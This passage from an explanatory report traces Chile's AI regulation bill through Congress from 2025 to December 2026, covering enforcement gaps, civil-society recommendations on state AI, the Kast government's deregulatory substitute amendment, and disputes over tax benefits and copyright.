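The bill covers state bodies, but Article 19 lets the Agency penalise "natural or legal persons" and doesn't mention state bodies. Many Chilean public services have no legal personality of their own, so a ministry could argue that the Agency cannot fine it. Even if the Agency could, the fine would mostly move money from one part of the state to another, and the bill has no personal penalty for the official in charge.

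Derechos Digitales's 2024 brief raised a related problem with the Senate's version of the data protection bill, which would have let constitutionally autonomous bodies, such as Congress, the courts and the public prosecutor, supervise themselves. The organisation wanted the Agency to oversee them, because otherwise people's protection, particularly against the state, would vary between institutions. The AI bill exempts prosecutors and some other authorities from its ban on live facial recognition, so the question of who supervises prosecutors would arise there too.

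In the 2026 submission, which focuses on state AI, Mantilla and Camacho find that no country in the region has clear and sufficient legislation on how governments develop, buy and use it. Only Peru has a general AI law. They describe the bills elsewhere since mid-2023 as attempts to replicate the European model, but do not say whether they consider this a mistake. They do not discuss the Chilean AI bill, and the submission is not a statement by Lara.

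Chile does have recommendations on automated systems, which the Council for Transparency, the country's freedom of information authority, issued in August 2024. The Council advised public bodies to publish which systems they use, who supplied them, how they work, where to complain and any impact assessments. It also advised them not to refuse a request for information because a system is complex or opaque. Mantilla and Camacho object that the Council has not monitored compliance, and they found that public authorities do not follow the advice. Secrecy was already a problem in 2021, when a study for Derechos Digitales found that the managers of Alerta Niñez were withholding information on the ground that the system was a pilot.

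Making the rules binding may not be enough. In September 2025, Colombia issued a directive that binds its administration, requires an analysis of an algorithm's impact before use and sets up a group to follow progress. The submission found no compliance there either, though only five months had passed.

Derechos Digitales wants governments to publish regular human rights impact assessments, covering a system from its design and purchase to its daily operation, and to involve the groups the system affects most. It also recommends a moratorium on facial recognition in public places until the authorities show that it respects privacy. The Chilean bill only partly meets these recommendations. Its ban on live facial recognition exempts the police and prosecutors. High-risk systems need continuous risk assessment, and the bill's definition of risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the bill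 does not require anyone to carry out or publish a separate human rights impact assessment. Civil society's only formal role was its two seats on the Council. In Brazil, according to the submission, pressure from large technology companies helped turn compulsory assessments into optional ones.

### The strain on small regulators and firms

A new Agency would have to enforce the data protection law across the economy and then take on AI as well. Each case needs an investigator, technical knowledge and a reasoned decision within six months. Mantilla and Camacho, writing for Derechos Digitales, list the lack of technical and human capacity in the region's data protection authorities as a gap that governments need to fix. If Chile passes strict rules without fixing it, careful companies will pay to comply while careless ones run little risk.

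Small firms have a similar complaint. A start-up may need outside lawyers and engineers to meet Article 8, while a multinational already employs them. The bill allows lighter standards for smaller companies and gives them priority access to test spaces, but the ministry would still have to write those standards.

These are good reasons to phase in the duties and fund the Agency first, but weaker reasons to give people fewer rights. Telling an applicant that a program scored her takes little work, and a civil claim doesn't need the Agency. The government's 2026 plan to leave sanctions to other laws would relieve the Agency of some work, but Congress has just postponed the main such law covering automated decisions about people.

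## What happened to the bill in Congress, 2025 to December 2026

The Chamber of Deputies passed the 2024 bill after about 17 months, without the advisory council and apparently without making clear who would enforce it. President José Antonio Kast's government, which took office in March 2026, filed a substitute amendment in the Senate on 4 December 2026 to replace the whole text.

### The votes in the Chamber

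The Future Committee held 41 hearings on AI, according to *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the report that Boric's science ministry left for its successors. Of these, 24 were about the deputies' 2023 motion, and 17 took place after the government's bill arrived. On 31 May 2024, the committee decided to include the 24 earlier hearings in its report on the merged bill. It also chose the government's text as the basis for its work, so more than half of the hearings were about a text it had set aside. Derechos Digitales presumably gave its 10 July 2024 presentation at one of the 17 later hearings.

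Other witnesses complained about the drafting. Amunátegui and colleagues report that Amazon told the committee the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad. ALAI, an association of internet companies, expected the bill to bring heavy paperwork and legal uncertainty. The Council for Transparency warned that it could contradict existing law and restrict systems that people already used. Amazon and Derechos Digitales both found the wording too loose, though they probably wanted different changes.

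The committee unanimously approved the bill in general and issued its first report on 14 May 2025. The Chamber's Finance Committee then examined a single article, which funded one new department head in the science ministry, the only cost in the government's estimate. Members doubted that the estimate was complete but also objected to creating the post, and they recommended rejecting the article. The article was later removed on grounds of austerity, which left the bill with no funding article.

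The full Chamber approved the bill in general by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions. The science ministry's report gives two dates for this vote, May 2025 in the main text and 4 August 2025 in a footnote. The August date is more likely, because the footnote identifies the session and because the Finance Committee still had to do its work after 14 May. About two-fifths of the 155 deputies supported the bill, and 39 neither voted nor abstained.

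The bill then returned to the Future Committee, which considered more than 100 amendments and finished on 6 October 2025. If Digital Policy Alert is right to date the approved text 13 October, the Chamber voted on the articles about a week later. Deputies had asked for separate votes on several provisions, and some of those provisions failed. The Ministerio de Ciencia was unhappy enough with the result to recommend that the next government work from the committee's version rather than the one the Chamber sent to the Senate.

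### What the deputies changed

The most important change concerns enforcement, and it is also the hardest to establish. CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that neither the advisory council nor "a dedicated enforcement authority" advanced. The original bill assigned enforcement to the Personal Data Protection Agency rather than a dedicated authority, so CADE probably means that the articles giving the Agency its powers failed. A year later, however, CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* relayed a Senate summary in which the bill still creates a body to supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems.

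CADE's version seems more reliable because it describes what the Chamber had just done and fits the science ministry's remark that the bill reached the Senate incomplete. The Senate's summary may describe the bill as Boric's government first proposed it. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the approved text still contains a chapter on infringements and penalties. If they and CADE are both right, the Chamber passed a bill that includes fines but doesn't clearly put anyone in charge of imposing them.

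The deputies also rewrote the risk categories to apply to "uses" of AI rather than to systems. This should have answered the objection that one system can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. But the text defines "use" to include developing, testing and validating a system, as well as selling it or putting it into service. A company still training a model is therefore already "using" it, which brings back much of the uncertainty the change was supposed to remove.

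Two additions deal with transparency. Systems that generate audio, images, video or text would have to label the material or disclose that it has been artificially altered. The original bill's main notice duty covered only people dealing directly with a machine. The new rule would also protect a voter who sees a fabricated video of a candidate, if the video's maker complied.

CADE Project reports that the deputies also widened the mandate of the Council for Transparency under the freedom of information law. This change is the closest to Derechos Digitales' work on government AI. How much it would help depends on whether the Council could order disclosure or only recommend it.

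Boric's government also made the bill more favourable to industry. Its August 2025 amendments linked the bill to the national plan for data centres and called for programmes to teach people about AI. Article 1 now commits the state to promoting AI and the infrastructure it needs. Amunátegui and colleagues object that no other article explains how the state should do this, and that the commitment therefore has no practical legal effect.

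Aldo Valle, then Boric's science minister, said the bill offered "protected rights, enabled innovation, and public trust". The bill was in the Senate's committee on future challenges and science when Boric's government left office.

### Lincolao's case against the European model

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the Boric bill "incongruente" (inconsistent), according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (30 August 2026). She objected that it followed European legislation, which concentrates on preventing risks and banning uses. She wanted Chile to look instead to the United States and Singapore, which try to attract investment and innovation.

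In October Lincolao urged people to leave fear out of the debate and called the choice between innovation and safety a false one. "We want to enable development, creation, testing and experimentation at every level," she said in Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026). In her view, a country that only observes is a passenger. Her replacement for the bill would be more flexible and have no risk categories.

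This case is partly sound, because Chile has a small AI industry and few officials to supervise it, while European rules were written for places with plenty of both. Amunátegui and colleagues also cite a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, warned that uncertain rules and higher costs could shut European companies out of early AI innovation. But the Chilean bill already made some allowance for this by including test spaces and easier standards for small firms.

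The countries that Lincolao admires also regulate AI more than her contrast suggests. In 2025 California passed a law on large AI developers, which the Universidad Católica authors say covers more than half of the world's most important AI companies. Singapore has no general AI law, but it applies its financial services and personal data rules to AI and publishes guidance on testing. Singapore's approach depends on having functioning regulators, and Chile still has no data protection agency.

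Japan may be a better precedent for what Lincolao wants. Its 2025 law promotes AI, sets principles and has no risk categories. But before passing it, Japan reviewed its legal institutions to find where AI would cause serious problems, and it changed its copyright law to allow training models on protected works. The Senate committee's own expert process recommended something similar for Chile in 2023, finding that the country was not ready for a framework law and should first examine which existing rules did not fit AI. Without that review, Chile would be relying on existing laws without knowing where they fall short.

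### The tax benefit and the late amendment

At the end of August, the government promised to submit its substitute amendment within days. It took more than three months, partly because ministers disagreed about it.

Lincolao's draft drew technical, legal and fiscal objections from the ministry that manages relations with Congress, the president's own advisers and the Finance Ministry, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). The fiscal objection was to a proposal to give technology firms 100% accelerated depreciation. This presumably meant that a company could deduct the full cost of its servers from taxable profit in the first year, instead of over the years it uses them. The treasury would collect less tax at first and recover most of it later, but a firm that kept buying servers could keep deferring the tax.

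Finance Minister Jorge Quiroz's team rejected the benefit, T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 12 November. The dispute had little to do with people's rights, but it delayed the text that senators were waiting for.

The Senate committee eventually stopped waiting, and by 4 November its five members had unanimously approved the bill in general, CNN Chile reported. The bill was then ready for a vote by the full Senate. Rojo Edwards chairs the committee, and the other members are Daniella Cicardini, Ricardo Celis, Luciano Cruz-Coke and Manuel José Ossandón. The committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

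Senators from the left and the right agreed that Chile should legislate on AI, and they knew that the government intended to replace the articles. They could all vote yes while wanting quite different laws, so the vote does not show support for the European model.

In July 2026, the Chamber approved in general a separate bill on deepfakes, with 128 votes in favour. The two bills are easy to confuse because headlines such as Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026) also describe the deepfake bill as regulating AI.

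### The amendment of 4 December

The government met the deadline on its last day. Olmos and Rivera (2026) report in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that its amendment proposes a framework law that lets people develop, use and adopt AI without prior authorisation. The amendment focuses heavily on the state and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. Minister Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate".

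The 2024 bill never required a permit, as Boric's science ministry pointed out in 2025, so the freedom from prior authorisation is a smaller change than it sounds. The amendment would benefit companies by freeing them from the requirements for high-risk systems and from penalties specific to AI.

The table compares the two texts. Several entries are uncertain, particularly on bans and remedies.

| | The Chamber's text (October 2025) | The substitute amendment (December 2026) |
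|---|---|---|
| Permission before use | Not required | Not required |
| Risk categories | Four, applied to uses | None, according to Lincolao's plan in October |
| Bans | A list that includes harmful manipulation, social scoring and live biometric identification in public | Unclear; other laws would have to punish any banned use |
| Regulator | Unclear; advisory council removed, enforcement powers apparently lost | Probably the authorities that already apply each sectoral or general law |
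| Fines | Up to 20,000 UTM, according to the Senate's summary | None of its own |
| Individual remedies | Unclear whether the original right to sue survived | Probably those in existing law |
| Government's own AI | Covered, with a wider role for the Council for Transparency | The main focus, but with unclear duties |

According to the Senate's summary, the ban on live biometric identification has "very qualified" exceptions, so the Chamber probably kept the exception for the police in some form.

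Under the amendment, the shopping centre that scans visitors' faces for suspected shoplifters might no longer face a specific ban. A customer would probably have to rely on the data protection law, which treats biometric data as sensitive and generally requires consent, which a shopping centre can hardly get from everyone who walks in. That law's maximum fine for very serious infringements is also 20,000 UTM, so the amendment might reduce people's protection from this practice only slightly once the law and its Agency are working.

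The amendment would give people less protection against other uses of AI, such as social scoring. No existing Chilean law clearly prohibits social scoring, so a customer with a low score would have to show that it broke a rule on consumer protection, discrimination or personal data, which she would not have to do under a specific ban. The amendment's effect therefore depends much more on the laws it refers to than on its own articles, and those laws differ widely between sectors.

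Like the Universidad Católica proposal, the amendment drops the risk levels and relies on existing regulators. But the professors opposed any general framework law, and their plan included technical standards and public-sector audits to protect people. Without those, the amendment would adopt only the deregulating part of their plan.

Any new text the Senate approves would go back to the Chamber. The deputies who would vote on it took office in March 2026, so the 63 votes in 2025 are a poor guide to the result.

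### Copyright

The amendment also leaves open whether AI developers may use protected works without permission. Boric's government had included a copyright exception in the original bill. According to SCD, the Chilean society of musical authors and performers, which opposed the exception, the Future Committee first narrowed it to research and non-profit purposes, then rejected it unanimously (Radio Nuevo Mundo, *SCD sobre el nuevo artículo que modifica la ley de propiedad intelectual*, 2026). The Chamber's text instead lists copyright infringement among the incidents that an AI system can cause.

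Kast's government tried again in a large package of economic reforms. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Quiroz promised a third version of the article, while members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged in the package. Olmos and Rivera now list protected works and tax incentives as matters for debate on the AI bill. Senators could propose a copyright exception themselves, but under Chile's constitution only the President can propose tax changes, so the Finance Ministry still controls the depreciation benefit.

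### Reactions to the change of course

Three months before the government filed the text, experts responding to the plan told La Tercera that the difficulty would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*). Renzo Gandolfi took a different view in his 3 November column, *Ley de IA en Chile* (2026). He argues that Chile should ask which form of governance would protect people while the country builds its own AI capabilities, rather than treat the debate as a contest between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to restrict it. He also warns about the risk of regulating too late.

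That warning applies to both governments. Deputies introduced their first motion in April 2023, and Chile still has no AI law. Starting again in the Senate will add to the delay, although passing the Chamber's text quickly would have left it uncertain who would enforce the law.

It is unclear how Lara or Derechos Digitales responded to the Chamber's text, the change of course or the amendment. A law focused on the state could easily require the human rights impact assessments that the organisation has asked the region's governments to publish. But unless another law punished officials who ignored this requirement, public bodies might treat it much as they have treated the Council for Transparency's advice.
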